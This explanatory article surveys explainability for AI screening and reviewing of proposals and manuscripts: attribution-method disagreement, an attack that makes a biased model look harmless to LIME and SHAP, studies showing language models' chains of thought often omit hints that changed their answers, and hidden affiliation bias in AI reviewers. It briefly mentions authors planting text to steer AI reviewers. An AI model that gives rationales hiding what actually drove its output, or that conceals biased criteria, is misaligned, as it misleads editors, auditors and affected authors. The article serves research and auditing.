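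Carbonell Cortés and colleagues call explainability the system's "major limitation" and say that the charts can't yet provide meaningful feedback to checkers or applicants. They suggest adding methods like LIME and gradient-based methods, which measure how sensitive the output is to tiny changes in the input.

### When the methods disagree

Using several methods would help if they gave similar answers. In *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022) tested whether they do by applying six methods (LIME, a version of SHAP and four gradient methods) to the same model predictions.

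Their text experiment is the most relevant to manuscripts. They trained a neural network to sort sentences from news articles into four topics, and had each method list the 11 words that mattered most to a prediction. For most pairs of methods, fewer than 10% of the words appeared in both lists at the same position.

That measure is strict. If one method's top three words are A, B, C and another's are D, A, B, the lists share two words, but neither word is in the same position in both. When Krishna and colleagues ignored the order, two closely related gradient methods shared 61% of their top words, which was one of the better results. Even with that much overlap, an author could receive two copies of the same abstract with quite different words highlighted.

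The methods agreed much more when they ranked larger parts of the input. When Krishna and colleagues divided photographs into regions, the rankings from LIME and SHAP had a correlation of about 0.90. They also found more disagreement for text than for tables with a few columns. Explaining proposals by section, as the Foundation has decided to do, may therefore be better than highlighting individual words, though nobody has tested this on proposals.

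Krishna and colleagues also interviewed 25 data scientists who regularly use these methods. Twenty-one had often encountered disagreements between methods, and 24 thought that the raw numbers from different methods weren't comparable, so they compared the rankings instead. An applicant who receives a share of 0.1 is unlikely to know that specialists would disregard the number.

In a later study, Krishna and colleagues showed 24 or 25 data scientists and researchers (the paper gives both numbers) pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of the responses, people either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know what to do. Since these specialists usually had no principled way to choose, a programme officer can hardly be expected to have one.

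*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training the model so that explanation methods disagree less. Editors would then see fewer contradictory charts, but two methods can agree and both be wrong about how the model reached its decision.

### What no attribution method can promise

Better software can't remove some of these problems. Some attribution methods, including SHAP, are both "complete" and "linear". A method is complete if the shares add up to the difference between the output and a baseline, as the Shapley values did above. It is linear if the shares for a sum of two models are the sums of their shares. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that for moderately flexible models, including neural networks, any method with both properties can do no better than random guessing for inferring how the model behaves.

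In both invented proposals, each section has a share of 0.25, so an applicant can't tell from the shares whether removing a section would lower the score by 0.1 or 0.5. The theorem proves that attributions *can* fail in this way, but not how often they do with models that people actually use. It is a good reason not to assume that a SHAP value is enough to answer an applicant's question, though it doesn't prove that a particular value is misleading.

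Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then testing it by running the model again. If an applicant asks whether a clearer work plan would have avoided the flag, the funder can rewrite the work plan and rescore the proposal. This produces a counterfactual explanation with only a few more predictions.

A more recent result concerns features that rise and fall together, such as the number of pages and the number of words. *The Attribution Impossibility (2026)* proves that in such cases no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete. The core of the proof is short. Two models can predict equally well although one relies more on pages and the other more on words. A faithful ranking has to put pages first for one model and words first for the other, while a stable ranking has to be the same for both. The only escape is to leave the two features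 unranked, and then the ranking isn't complete. ("Complete" here means that the ranking orders every pair of features, and has nothing to do with shares adding up.)

Because the Foundation retrains its models every year, two applicants with almost identical proposals could receive different explanations in consecutive years even if the models were equally accurate. A funder could avoid giving a false impression by grouping related features, such as page count and word count, and reporting that length mattered, without claiming to know which feature mattered more.

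### Hiding what a model relies on

Developers can also make attributions misleading on purpose. In 2020, Dylan Slack and colleagues demonstrated an attack that exploits the artificial inputs that LIME and SHAP create. These inputs often look different from real ones, so a dishonest developer can build a model that detects them. The model discriminates in real cases but relies on a harmless feature for artificial ones, so the explanation names the harmless feature.

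Rawal and colleagues repeated the attack in ten experiments on crime and credit data, using models that based their decisions entirely on race or gender. In nine experiments, LIME and SHAP ranked that feature first in no more than 5% of cases. In the tenth they did better, but still ranked the decoy first more often than the true feature.

A company selling a screening model could use the same trick to hide that the model penalised submissions from certain countries, and a journal that looked only at the company's SHAP charts would not find out. The demonstration shows that a determined developer could do this, but it isn't evidence that any vendor has. Still, a company's explanation of its own model is weak evidence of fairness unless someone independent can test the model on real submissions.

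### Explaining a model from its past outputs

Rawal and colleagues' own method, Rule of Thumb, avoids artificial inputs altogether. It measures how well each feature helps an observer predict the model's output. The method needs only a collection of real submissions and the outputs that the model has already given them. It looks for functions that satisfy, as nearly as possible:

C(x) ≈ F( G + Σ fⱼ(xⱼ) )

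C(x) is the model's output for submission x. G is the best guess for someone who knows nothing about the submission, and fⱼ(xⱼ) is how much that guess should change once she learns the value of feature j. F converts the sum of G and these changes into a probability where necessary. The software hides features at random while fitting these functions, so that the sum gives a reasonable guess however many features she knows. The value of fⱼ(xⱼ) is then the importance of feature j for that submission.

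Rule of Thumb never queries the model, so the attack that defeats LIME and SHAP doesn't work on it. In each of the ten experiments, it identified race or gender as the most important feature at least 89% of the time, and in six it did so every time. But Rawal and colleagues tested it only against an attack designed for other methods, and someone who wanted to fool Rule of Thumb would try a different one.

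It is also much faster when there are many outputs to explain. Rawal and colleagues applied it to a language model that predicts the outcome of appeals in Indian courts. On a laptop, the first explanation took about 19 minutes and each further one took less than a tenth of a millisecond. SHAP averaged 22 minutes per explanation.

Rawal and colleagues then compared the explanations with passages that law students had marked as important to the judgment. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, Rule of Thumb scored 0.77, SHAP 0.74 and LIME 0.62. They acknowledge that this measures agreement with the students and doesn't necessarily show which explanations are better. A model can reach the right verdict for reasons that no law student would recognise, and a faithful explanation of those reasons would score badly.

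Rule of Thumb has a more basic limitation for an individual applicant, because a feature can predict an output without having caused it. A screening model might flag proposals only for small samples. If small studies also tend to have short reference lists, list length alone would predict the flag better than chance. Rule of Thumb would therefore give list length some importance, even though adding references wouldn't change the flag. European data protection law requires an explanation of the principles "actually applied", which in this example don't include the length of the reference list.

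Rawal and colleagues altered a medical dataset so that age had no correlation with diabetes, then trained a model on it. SHAP and LIME still gave age some importance, while Rule of Thumb gave it almost none. Whether giving age some importance is an error depends on what one wants to explain. Rule of Thumb gave the better answer for a researcher studying diabetes. But a model can respond to a feature that is useless for prediction, and a person subject to the model's decision would want to know if it did.

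### A model that predicted reviewers' scores from surface features

The best-known attempt to explain a model of peer review used LIME. In 2021, Checco, Bracciale and colleagues described a neural network they had trained on about 3,300 papers from three engineering and machine-learning conferences, along with the reviewers' scores or the final decisions. The inputs were common-word frequencies, several readability scores, and measures of format such as page count and file size, none of which represented whether an argument was valid.

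The network still predicted the average reviewer score for the machine-learning papers with a median error of 0.79 points out of 10. This was better than always guessing the middle score, but even a guess near the middle is seldom far off, because reviewers rarely use the ends of the scale.

For one accepted paper, LIME indicated that not containing the word "quadratic", having few sentences and using many difficult words raised the prediction, while having few pages, little text and few syllables per word lowered it. The paper's author would have trouble using this explanation. Sentences, pages and total text all measure length, yet being short apparently both helped and hurt. When features are this closely related, LIME may divide the credit between them largely by accident.

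The explanations also didn't generalise from one paper to another. Words such as "quadratic" and "hyperparameters" raised the prediction for some papers and lowered it for others. If an author passed on the advice from one explanation to a colleague, it could have the opposite effect on the colleague's paper.

LIME was more useful for finding faults in the model. In another explanation, the absence of the word "decoding" counted against a paper. Checco and colleagues concluded that the network had probably learned a peculiarity of a conference with many papers on decoding. In an early version, certain first names raised the prediction. No editor would defend that criterion, and a single explanation was enough to reveal it.

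Checco and colleagues gave the network only surface features, so its reliance on them doesn't prove that reviewers judge papers by their appearance. They offer two possible reasons why those features predicted the scores. Careless presentation may go with careless research, in which case readability is a reasonable, if crude, sign of quality. Or a bad first impression may prejudice reviewers against good research. LIME can't distinguish between these, because it explains what the network does, not why the reviewers gave the scores it learned from.

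In either case, a journal that used such a network for screening would penalise authors for their prose before anyone had considered their results. Checco and colleagues think this could particularly hurt authors who write in English as a second language and those from countries whose earlier papers reviewers tended to reject. They didn't measure the size of either effect. They suggest using such a tool to warn authors before a submitted paper goes out for peer review, so that they can fix presentation problems that might give reviewers a bad impression of the research.

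### Auditing many decisions instead of explaining one

Post-hoc methods are much more useful for auditing a model than for explaining a single flag. Even if an attribution method is wrong about some papers, an auditor who reviews many of them may still notice that first names keep appearing among the most influential features, and can then investigate with a more direct test. An author who receives one faulty explanation has no other cases to compare it with.

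Audits can also check whether a model's decisions are related to information it never received. Rawal and colleagues had GPT-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model, pick candidates for computing jobs from their résumés. They then added each candidate's race, gender and political orientation to the data for Rule of Thumb, and found that these details hardly helped predict who passed. A funder could do the same with applicants' countries or career stages, even if it had removed those details before screening. The résumé test was easy, though, because the candidates included teachers and accountants, so occupation settled most cases. Bias is more likely to matter among proposals close to a cut-off, so an auditor should examine those separately.

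Outside auditors usually can't query the model, so a common solution is to train an imitation of it on its published outputs and then explain the imitation. Journalists at The Markup audited Amazon's product rankings this way. Rawal and colleagues repeated the audit with several imitations, whose accuracies were between 69% and 72%. SHAP showed an advantage for Amazon's own brands in all of them, but the order of the remaining features depended on the imitation. An auditor of a journal's screening model should therefore report only the findings that hold across different imitations, or use a method that doesn't need an imitation.

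The most convincing way to test whether a specific feature affects flagging is to change it in real submissions and rerun the actual model. Suppose a journal takes 500 flagged manuscripts, has a copy-editor correct only the English, and rescores them. The edited texts are still complete, plausible papers, so the model isn't processing fragments unlike anything in its training data. If 90 manuscripts lose their flags, the journal has learned that its model seriously penalises poor English. It can also truthfully tell those 90 authors that better English would have prevented the flag. For the other 410, it knows only that correcting the English wasn't enough.

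## Does a language model's written rationale give the reason for its recommendation?

A classifier outputs only a score, which someone has to explain with a separate method. A language model can also write a rationale, the reasons it gives for its score, but those may not be what produced the score. If it rates the invented manuscript 3 out of 10 "because the sample is too small", the editor may feel that she already knows why the score is low, even though something else may have lowered it.

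A language model generates a review piece by piece, calculating at each point what text is likely to follow the manuscript, the instructions and what it has written so far. If the score comes first, the reasons after it can't have influenced it and are just the kind of text that tends to follow such a score. If the reasons come first, they can influence the score, but so can everything else in the input, such as the author's university or the tone of the abstract. Human reviewers often attribute a low score to a small sample and rarely to a university, so a model trained on human writing will probably write about the sample even if the university lowered the score.

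A model's explanation can differ from its actual computation even in arithmetic. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) describes how researchers traced the steps Claude 3.5 Haiku uses to add 36 and 59. Part of the calculation worked like a lookup table for sums of a number near 36 and a number near 60. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding the digits and carrying the one, the method taught in school.

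### Changing something that shouldn't matter

Researchers can rarely observe directly what produced an answer, so they run experiments. Young (2026), in *Lie to Me*, sets out the usual procedure for multiple-choice questions:

1. Put a question to the model and record its answer.
2. Ask again with a hint that points to a wrong answer, for example that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
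3. Keep the case only if the model switches to C.
4. Check whether the model's written reasoning mentions the professor.

The faithfulness rate is the share of the kept cases that pass the last step. If 50 of 200 answers switch to C and the reasoning mentions the professor in 20 of those 50, the rate is 40%.

Barez and colleagues describe an early result, published in 2023, for which Turpin and colleagues arranged a prompt so that the correct option was always in the same position. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 then often chose that position even when it was wrong, and accuracy on a set of tasks fell by as much as 36%. The explanations never mentioned the position and instead gave detailed arguments for the wrong answers.

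Turpin and colleagues examined chains of thought, the step-by-step working that a model writes before its answer. Developers now train "reasoning models" to write much longer chains. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic, the company that develops Claude, tried six kinds of hint on two such models. Young reports that, in cases where the hint affected the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in its reasoning only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 only 39%. The chains that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that mentioned it, so the length of a rationale isn't evidence that it is complete.

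These rates depend heavily on how researchers run the test. *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports 59% for DeepSeek-R1 and 7% for a DeepSeek model without the reasoning training. Young reports 74.8% for DeepSeek-R1 and suggests that this may be higher than Anthropic's 39% because of more explicit hints, a looser definition of acknowledgement, or updates to the model.

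Young tested 12 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and collected 10,276 answers that a hint had changed. The models' written reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, ranging from 39.7% to 89.9% between models. The rate was highest, at 79.4%, when the hint was presented as coming from unauthorised access to the answer key. It was 53.9% when the hint was a professor's opinion, and 35.5% when the hint was that the model had given the same answer before. An author's reputation seems more like a professor's opinion than a stolen answer key, so an AI review may be especially likely to leave out that influence.

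Young also used a simple keyword search to compare the working with the final reply to the user. The working mentioned the hint in about 87.5% of cases, and the final reply did in about 28.6%. For one OpenAI model, the figures were 93% and zero. Replies to multiple-choice questions can be very short, which may explain part of the gap. Still, an editor normally receives only the final review, so a journal that wants the fuller account would have to obtain and keep the working too.

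Planted hints are artificial, but *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports unfaithful reasoning on standard test questions that contain no hints. One sign is that a model gives the same answer to two questions that cannot both have that answer, and supports it with a different argument each time.

### Incomplete, or false?

Barez and colleagues conclude that a chain of thought isn't enough to explain an answer. They want its steps to be sound, the answer to depend on those steps, and the chain to include every relevant cause. They would keep using chains of thought to communicate, and verify them separately by experiment.

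Zaman and Srivastava (2025), in *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?*, object that leaving out a hint may make an explanation incomplete without making it false, since any short account of a huge calculation has to omit something. They took chains of thought that had failed the hint test and replaced each with three dots. If the answer changed, the written reasoning must have affected it. The answer changed in more than 20% of cases in many settings, and in up to 60% for one small model. They also found that a hint can affect the answer through the written reasoning without appearing in it, for instance by changing which arguments the model writes down.

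Zaman and Srivastava also generated 128 answers per question and estimated the chance that at least one of *k* answers would mention the hint. For one model given the professor's opinion, the chance was close to 90% with 16 answers. That figure can mislead, because the chance rises with *k* whenever some but not all answers mention the hint. If 2 of 10 answers mention it, the chance is 20% for one answer and about 78% for five. Zaman and Srivastava reply that extra answers barely raised the chance for two other kinds of hint, so the measure distinguishes between cases.

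Their objection is a good reason not to dismiss every rationale as invented. It helps an author less, because a journal normally sends her one review, not sixteen. If the model scored her lower because of her university, a rationale that mentions everything else still omits the reason she would want to contest.

### What moves an AI reviewer's score

Judging two essays is closer to peer review than answering multiple-choice questions is. In *The Judge Who Never Admits*, Marioriyad, Asgari and colleagues (2026) gave six models pairs of texts and asked which was better and why. They attached irrelevant labels to the texts, such as "old (1950)" and "new (2025)", then swapped the labels. With creative writing, the rate at which Claude 3 Haiku chose the first text changed by 71 percentage points after the swap, and none of its reasons mentioned the date. With factual answers, GPT-4o's rate changed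 by 30 points, and its reasons didn't mention the date either.

Two models disclosed the date more often. On the factual answers, Gemma 3 mentioned it in 46% of its reasons and Qwen3 in 57%, but their choices still shifted by 37 and 32 points. A rationale can therefore report a bad cause accurately, which helps an auditor but doesn't make the verdict fair. All six models are more than a year old, so these rates may not hold for current ones.

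In *Justice in Judgment*, Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025) had nine models review 252 machine-learning papers, changing only details such as the author's name or university between versions. Among papers the conference had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the version from a highly ranked university the better score in 25% of comparisons and the version from a lower-ranked one in 7%. The rest were ties.

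Tied scores can hide a preference. A model calculates a probability for each possible score and, in this experiment, output the most likely one. Suppose the probability of a 6 rises from 55% to 70% when the university changes, and the remaining probability is on a 5. The output is 6 both times, but the probability-weighted average rises from 5.55 to 5.70. When Macharla Vasu and colleagues compared these averages for Ministral 8B, a small model, almost no ties remained, and the highly ranked university had the higher average in 69% of comparisons. Many of these differences may be tiny, but a small difference can still matter for a borderline paper.

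The written reviews sometimes revealed the preference. One by Gemini listed an affiliation with the University of Lagos as a minor concern because it might mean limited resources. Another review described the authors' affiliation with Carnegie Mellon as a good sign. DeepSeek-R1 generally mentioned affiliations without judging them. The researchers looked for examples and didn't report how often each kind occurred, so a journal can't assume the university had no effect just because a review doesn't mention it.

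Howell, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Prestige over merit*, collected 402,500 responses from GPT-4o-mini about ten published papers. Attributing a paper to a less prestigious university lowered its quality scores by about 1% or less and raised the share of simulated reviews advising rejection from 6.7% to 7.2%. The effect on rejection was statistically fragile, but these papers had already passed peer review at a leading journal, so most were far from rejection.

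Howell and colleagues requested the score, the comments and the recommendation in separate prompts. That is reasonable in an experiment, but a journal's tool might work the same way. It would then generate the score and the comments in separate runs, neither with access to the other's output. Presenting the comments as the reasons for the score would be misleading.

Removing names may not be enough to hide authors' identities from a model. GPT-4o-mini could at first identify who really wrote six of the ten papers, because earlier versions or press coverage were in its training data. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts to prevent this.

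In *Style over Substance?*, Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026) used Claude Opus 5 to rewrite 504 conference submissions in more confident and more cautious language, instructing it to preserve the content. For example, a confident version might say that a method preserves a paper's content, while a cautious one describes the method as "seeking to preserve" it. Six other models then reviewed the versions and consistently favoured the confident ones. Differences between wording typical of native and non-native writers had smaller effects that varied by model.

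When the wording changed, the reviews also differed in which aspects of the paper they covered and whether they praised or criticised them. An author could therefore get a different list of scientific weaknesses because she had written "may" more often. Some of this difference would probably appear between two reviews of the same text. The cautious versions were also unusual, with 13.6 hedging expressions per thousand words against 1.5 in the originals, and a reviewer could fairly treat a heavily hedged claim as weaker. Even so, the author couldn't tell from a rationale criticising the evidence that her phrasing had contributed.

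*Faithful or Fabricated?* (2026) reports that cues about a summary's length or confidence changed both the verdicts and the reasons, even when the summaries were identical. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), papers written by language models scored higher on average than papers written by people, whichever model reviewed them. This is weaker evidence of bias because the papers themselves differed.

**Planted text.** An author can also plant text in a manuscript to steer an AI reviewer. Howell and colleagues list such attacks among the documented risks. If one succeeds, the review may contain ordinary-looking praise, so an editor shouldn't rely on the rationale to expose the attack. The journal needs to inspect the submitted file.

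### How much does the score change from run to run?

A model may give the same paper a different score when run again. *Review Arcade* (2026) ran four open-weight models three times on each paper with the same prompt. For 40.5% of papers, at least one score differed from the others, and for 22.1% the gap was more than half a point. Yet the models' average error hardly changed between runs, because the individual changes largely cancelled out. A company could therefore truthfully advertise stable accuracy even if a paper's score depended on which run the editor received. *Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck* (2026) found only mild variation in one purpose-built scoring tool, but regraded just ten papers.

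Human reviewers are inconsistent too. *APRES* (2026) cites experiments at a large machine-learning conference suggesting that about half of the accepted papers would have been different if the organisers had rerun the review. It found that committees of language models agreed with one another more than human committees do. Agreement between runs means that a score depends less on chance, but it doesn't show what produced the score, because a model that marks down the same universities every time would also be consistent.

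Run-to-run variation also affects how a journal should test for bias. If a paper's score falls from 6 to 5 after someone changes the university listed on it, the drop could be chance. The journal would need to have the model review each version many times, or review both versions of many papers once each, and compare the average scores. In the experiment on wording, Macharla Vasu and colleagues measured run-to-run variation for every reviewing model to help interpret their results.

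### Checking a rationale as an argument

An editor doesn't always need to know what caused the score. She may just want to know whether the paper has the faults that the review describes. In this second use, the rationale is an argument, and she can check its claims against the manuscript wherever they came from. Suppose the AI reviewer writes this about the invented manuscript, a study of a tutoring programme:

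> The paper reports results for only 24 of the 60 students enrolled. It tests nine outcomes without correcting for multiple comparisons. The missing students could explain the whole effect, and the contribution is incremental. I therefore recommend rejection (3/10).

| Claim | How the editor can check it | What she can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Results cover only 24 of 60 students | Read the methods and results | Whether it is true |
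| Nine outcomes, no correction | Count the tests and read the analysis section | Whether it is true |
| Missing students could explain the effect | Ask a specialist, or recalculate with different assumptions about them | Whether it is plausible |
| The contribution is incremental | Ask which earlier work already did this, and read it | Whether there is a case for it |
| "Therefore" 3 out of 10 | Change the paper and rerun the model | Nothing from the manuscript alone |

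If the first two claims are true, the editor has found real problems, and it doesn't matter that software pointed them out. This is the best case for AI rationales. King and Worthington checked the claims in AI and human reviews against the manuscripts, because a fluent review can be rated highly even if it is generic or poorly grounded in the paper. The AI reviews contained fewer incorrect claims. Barez and colleagues describe a similar defence in medicine, where an explanation from textbook knowledge can help a doctor verify a diagnosis that the model reached in a different way. They warn that such an explanation can also encourage too much trust and hide a systematic bias.

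The word "therefore" is different because it makes a claim about the model. Barez and colleagues suggest testing such claims by replacing a stated reason with its opposite. If the answer stays the same, it didn't depend on that reason. Here the journal could edit a private copy to report results for all 60 students, then have the model review both versions several times. If the edited copy still averages about 3, the missing students probably didn't lower the score.

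An editor who checks each claim also can't tell whether the model applied its standards evenly. If it marks a paper down because of the author's university and then lists three real faults, the editor will confirm all three. To discover the bias, she would have to compare many submissions or rerun the model with the university changed.

### Why a log is better evidence

A journal can make a rationale more informative by requiring the model to give its reasons before the score. *Faithful or Fabricated?* tests a strict version in which the model first writes notes on each criterion, with supporting passages. The software then locks the notes, and the model must score from them alone. Because the notes come first, they can determine the score, unlike reasons written afterwards. But they may still be unfair, because the author's wording or reputation may have influenced which faults the model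 listed. With a reasoning model, the order of the visible text also doesn't reliably show whether the reasons came before the verdict, since the model may have reached one in its hidden reasoning before starting the review.

A rationale that the model writes after the score is another output of the system that needs explaining. A log that the software keeps during the review records some of what went into the score, including the exact model version, the instructions, the criteria, the text the model received, and every run. In the National Endowment for the Humanities case, the "DEI Rationale" column looked like a set of reasons, but the prompt showed that nobody had defined DEI for the model.

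Instructions can affect a score in ways that an author couldn't guess from the review. *Beyond Imitation* (2026) found that review templates strongly influence the scores of AI reviewers. The instructions for one system, AgentReview, forbid scores of 7 or more before the authors have replied to the reviews, unless the paper is exceptional. Its scores fall mostly between 4 and 6. An author with a 6 might work for weeks on the listed weaknesses without learning that the instructions had almost ruled out a 7.

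Someone else can use the log to repeat the review, change one thing at a time and measure the difference, without relying on the model's own account of why it gave this paper a 3. The log alone doesn't show the reason, and these tests are possible only while the same model is available. If the journal waits for an appeal and the vendor has withdrawn that version by then, the log still shows what went into the review, but nobody can rerun it to find out what affected the score.

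## Do explanations help reviewers and editors rely on AI advice correctly?

An editor with forty submissions to sort will read each recommendation and any explanation that comes with it, then decide how far to believe them without rerunning the model to test its reasons. The explanation helps her only if it leads her to accept more of the good advice or reject more of the bad. Even a faithful explanation can fail to do this, because she may not read it or may be more impressed by it than she should be.

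### Measuring whether people rely on advice correctly

Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, define two measures of reliance for experiments in which people answer a question both before and after seeing the AI's advice. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) gives them in full:

relative AI reliance = (cases where the person was wrong, the AI was right, and the person ended up right) / (all cases where the person was wrong and the AI was right)

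relative self-reliance = (cases where the person was right, the AI was wrong, and the person ended up right) / (all cases where the person was right and the AI was wrong)

Someone who relies on advice perfectly scores 100% on both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Low relative AI reliance means under-reliance, and low relative self-reliance means over-reliance. The weight of advice measures only how far people moved toward the advice, not whether they should have.

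Suppose a journal plants a statistical error in half of 100 old manuscripts, then asks a reviewer and an AI which ones contain an error. Each is correct on 70 manuscripts. They give the same answer on 60, of which 50 are right and 10 wrong, and the reviewer keeps her answer whenever the AI agrees with it. They disagree on the other 40, with the AI right on 20 and the reviewer right on the other 20.

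| | Advice alone | Advice with explanations |
|---|---|---|
| She was wrong and switches to the AI's right answer | 10 of 20 (50%) | 15 of 20 (75%) |
| She was right and resists the AI's wrong answer | 15 of 20 (75%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| Final answers that agree with the AI | 75 of 100 | 85 of 100 |
| Final answers that are right | 75 of 100 | 75 of 100 |

When reviewers see explanations, they become more willing to switch to the AI's advice, whether or not it is good. As a result, they agree with the AI more often without becoming more accurate.

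The same change in behaviour would look like a success if the AI were much better than she is. Suppose the AI is right about 32 of the 40 disputed manuscripts, so it scores 82 overall and she scores 58. At the percentages in the table, explanations would raise her final score from 72 to 78. They would still make her worse at resisting bad advice, and she would score higher, at 82, if she copied the AI every time.

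In *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?*, Bansal, Wu and colleagues (2020) noticed this pattern in earlier studies that seemed to show a benefit from explanations. In one, people tried to spot fake hotel reviews. They were right 51.1% of the time alone and 74.6% with help from an AI that gave explanations, but the AI alone was right 87.0% of the time. We can't tell from a study like this whether the explanations helped people recognise the AI's mistakes.

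Both of Schemmer's measures are based on outcomes, which can be unfair to the people being judged. Suppose a statistics checker is right 99 times in 100, and an editor accepts the one wrong result. By these measures, the editor over-relied on the checker, although accepting its result was reasonable. *In Search of Verifiability* (Fok and Weld, 2023) therefore distinguishes "outcome-graded" reliance from "strategy-graded" reliance, which depends on whether following the advice was sensible given what the person could know at the time. Strategy-graded reliance is a fairer way to judge an editor, though an author whose paper she wrongly rejected will care more about outcome-graded reliance.

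### Explanations mostly increase agreement

In the experiment *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants saw either one combined AI recommendation or a separate one for each type of data the AI had used. In each case, some of them also got a written explanation. Adding the explanation raised the rate of appropriate reliance by 2.1 percentage points when the advice was combined and by 3.8 points when it was split.

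There is no sign that explanations made people better at catching the AI's mistakes. When the AI was wrong, participants overrode it in 40.0% of cases without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference small enough to be chance. Either way, they failed to correct about three in five wrong recommendations. The paper warns against concluding that explanations helped people tell correct advice from incorrect advice, since the effect of explanations on how often people followed the AI didn't measurably differ between the two.

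Bansal and colleagues found much the same thing in an older and more detailed set of experiments with 1,626 people. Participants judged whether beer reviews or book reviews were positive or negative, or answered logic questions from the American law school admission test. The researchers chose examples on which the AI was about as accurate as people working alone, so that each could correct the other's mistakes. Each condition had about 100 participants.

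Everyone who got AI advice saw the recommendation and the AI's confidence in it. Some also saw an explanation, which was highlighted words or phrases for the reviews and a short written argument for the logic questions. This comparison is demanding because an explanation has to add something beyond a confidence figure, which software can produce easily.

On the beer reviews, people alone were right 82% of the time and the AI 84%. Together they were right 89% of the time when people saw only the AI's confidence figure, and 88% when the AI also highlighted the words behind its answer. No explanation, including those a human expert wrote, significantly improved accuracy over the confidence figure alone on any task. For the beer reviews and the logic questions, explaining the AI's answer made people more accurate when it was right and less accurate when it was wrong. These effects roughly cancelled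 out, as in the invented example.

Many participants liked the explanations anyway. On the beer reviews, 70% of those who saw the explanation people liked most rated the AI's help as useful, compared with 57% of those who saw only the AI's confidence. A journal therefore can't tell whether an explanation helped its editors just by asking them.

The type of explanation may affect which kind of mistake people make. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) uses Schemmer's two measures to compare explanations that show similar examples with explanations that list features. Relative AI reliance was between 0.3% and 32.9% higher with examples than with features alone, but relative self-reliance was between 1.0% and 24.6% lower with examples than with no explanation. The intervals are too wide to show how large either effect is. Still, the second result is some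 evidence that an editor would find it harder to overrule a wrong low score if the journal explained it by showing her three similar papers that it had rejected.

Meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, also haven't shown that explanations help. *Does More Advice Help?* (2024) cites one that found no significant difference in people's performance between AI advice with and without explanations. Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone published a broader one in *Nature Human Behaviour* in 2024. They pooled 106 experiments and found that people working with AI did worse, on average, than the better of the two alone, by 0.23 standard deviations. Whether the AI provided an explanation made no significant difference.

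Most of the experiments that Vaccaro and colleagues pooled varied whether people had AI help, so their comparison of explained with unexplained advice is mainly between different experiments. It is therefore weaker evidence about explanations than Bansal's, which randomly assigned who saw an explanation. Vaccaro and colleagues also found losses mostly in tasks where people made decisions, and gains in tasks where people created something. Peer review involves both, so a reviewer might write better comments with an AI's help and still make a worse recommendation.

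Expert reviewers may not be harder to mislead than these participants, who were mostly laypeople. *Does More Advice Help?* describes an earlier study in which explanations led people who said they knew the task well to defer to the software too much. Bansal's participants also had an incentive to be careful, because they earned a bonus for scoring above 90%, which they couldn't reach by copying an AI that was right 84% of the time. Reviewers usually get nothing for being right, and often never find out whether they were.

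### Explanations that make checking easier

Fok and Weld argue that explanations often fail because they don't help people verify the AI's answer. On their account, an explanation is useful only to the extent that it does this, whatever it reveals about the AI's reasoning. They add that in most tasks no explanation could make verification easy.

The best experimental evidence that explanations can reduce over-reliance comes from five studies with 731 participants, published by Helena Vasconcelos and colleagues in 2023. Participants had to find the exit of a maze with help from a simulated AI. When the maze was hard, and tracing a route already drawn took much less effort than finding one, explanations reduced over-reliance compared with the answer alone. People relied on wrong answers more when the explanation was hard to follow, and less when they could earn more by being right. Vasconcelos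 and colleagues conclude that over-reliance is partly a choice people make when checking doesn't seem worth the effort.

The theory also fits most of Bansal's results. A reader shown the most positive sentence in a beer review still has to read the rest to know whether the review is positive overall, and the highlight may encourage her to stop before a negative ending. Checking an argument for one answer to a logic question is no easier than solving the question. This would explain why explanations written by an expert did no better, since they were more convincing but no easier to check.

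The book reviews are a partial exception. When the AI was wrong about them, people who saw an explanation of its answer were about 5% more accurate than those who saw only its confidence. People working alone easily avoided most of the AI's mistakes on these reviews, so participants may have spotted them regardless of the explanation. Bansal and colleagues suggest that participants then learned to trust the AI less. They were told the right answer after every review, which is feedback that editors don't get.

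Fok and Weld's theory is too easy to apply after the fact. If an explanation doesn't help, one can always say that it didn't make checking easy enough. For a fair test, researchers have to decide in advance how hard checking is and then vary it, as Vasconcelos and colleagues did. The size of the effect in a maze, where a route either reaches the exit or doesn't, may not carry over to manuscripts.

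In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), participants could consult both the AI's explanations and the evidence behind them. Those who used the explanations more tended to express more reliance on the system, while those who used the evidence more tended to express less. These are correlations, and the first is small (r = 0.26). People who already doubted the AI may have been more inclined to look at the evidence.

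In peer review, some parts of an explanation are easier to check than others. In the AI review of the invented tutoring study, the editor could quickly confirm that students were missing, but not that the contribution was incremental. Fok and Weld's theory predicts that the first criticism will improve her decisions, while the second will mostly make her more inclined to agree. A page number or an exact quotation from the manuscript might therefore help her more than another paragraph of reasons. The laboratory results make this a reasonable inference, but the studies of AI at real conferences didn't test it.

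### AI feedback for reviewers at ICLR

*Can LLM feedback enhance review quality?* (Thakkar, Yuksekgonul and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial that the International Conference on Learning Representations (ICLR) ran during its 2025 review period. The trial covered nearly 45,000 reviews, about half of them assigned to get AI feedback. It varied only whether reviewers got the feedback, so it can't show whether one way of explaining that feedback works better than another.

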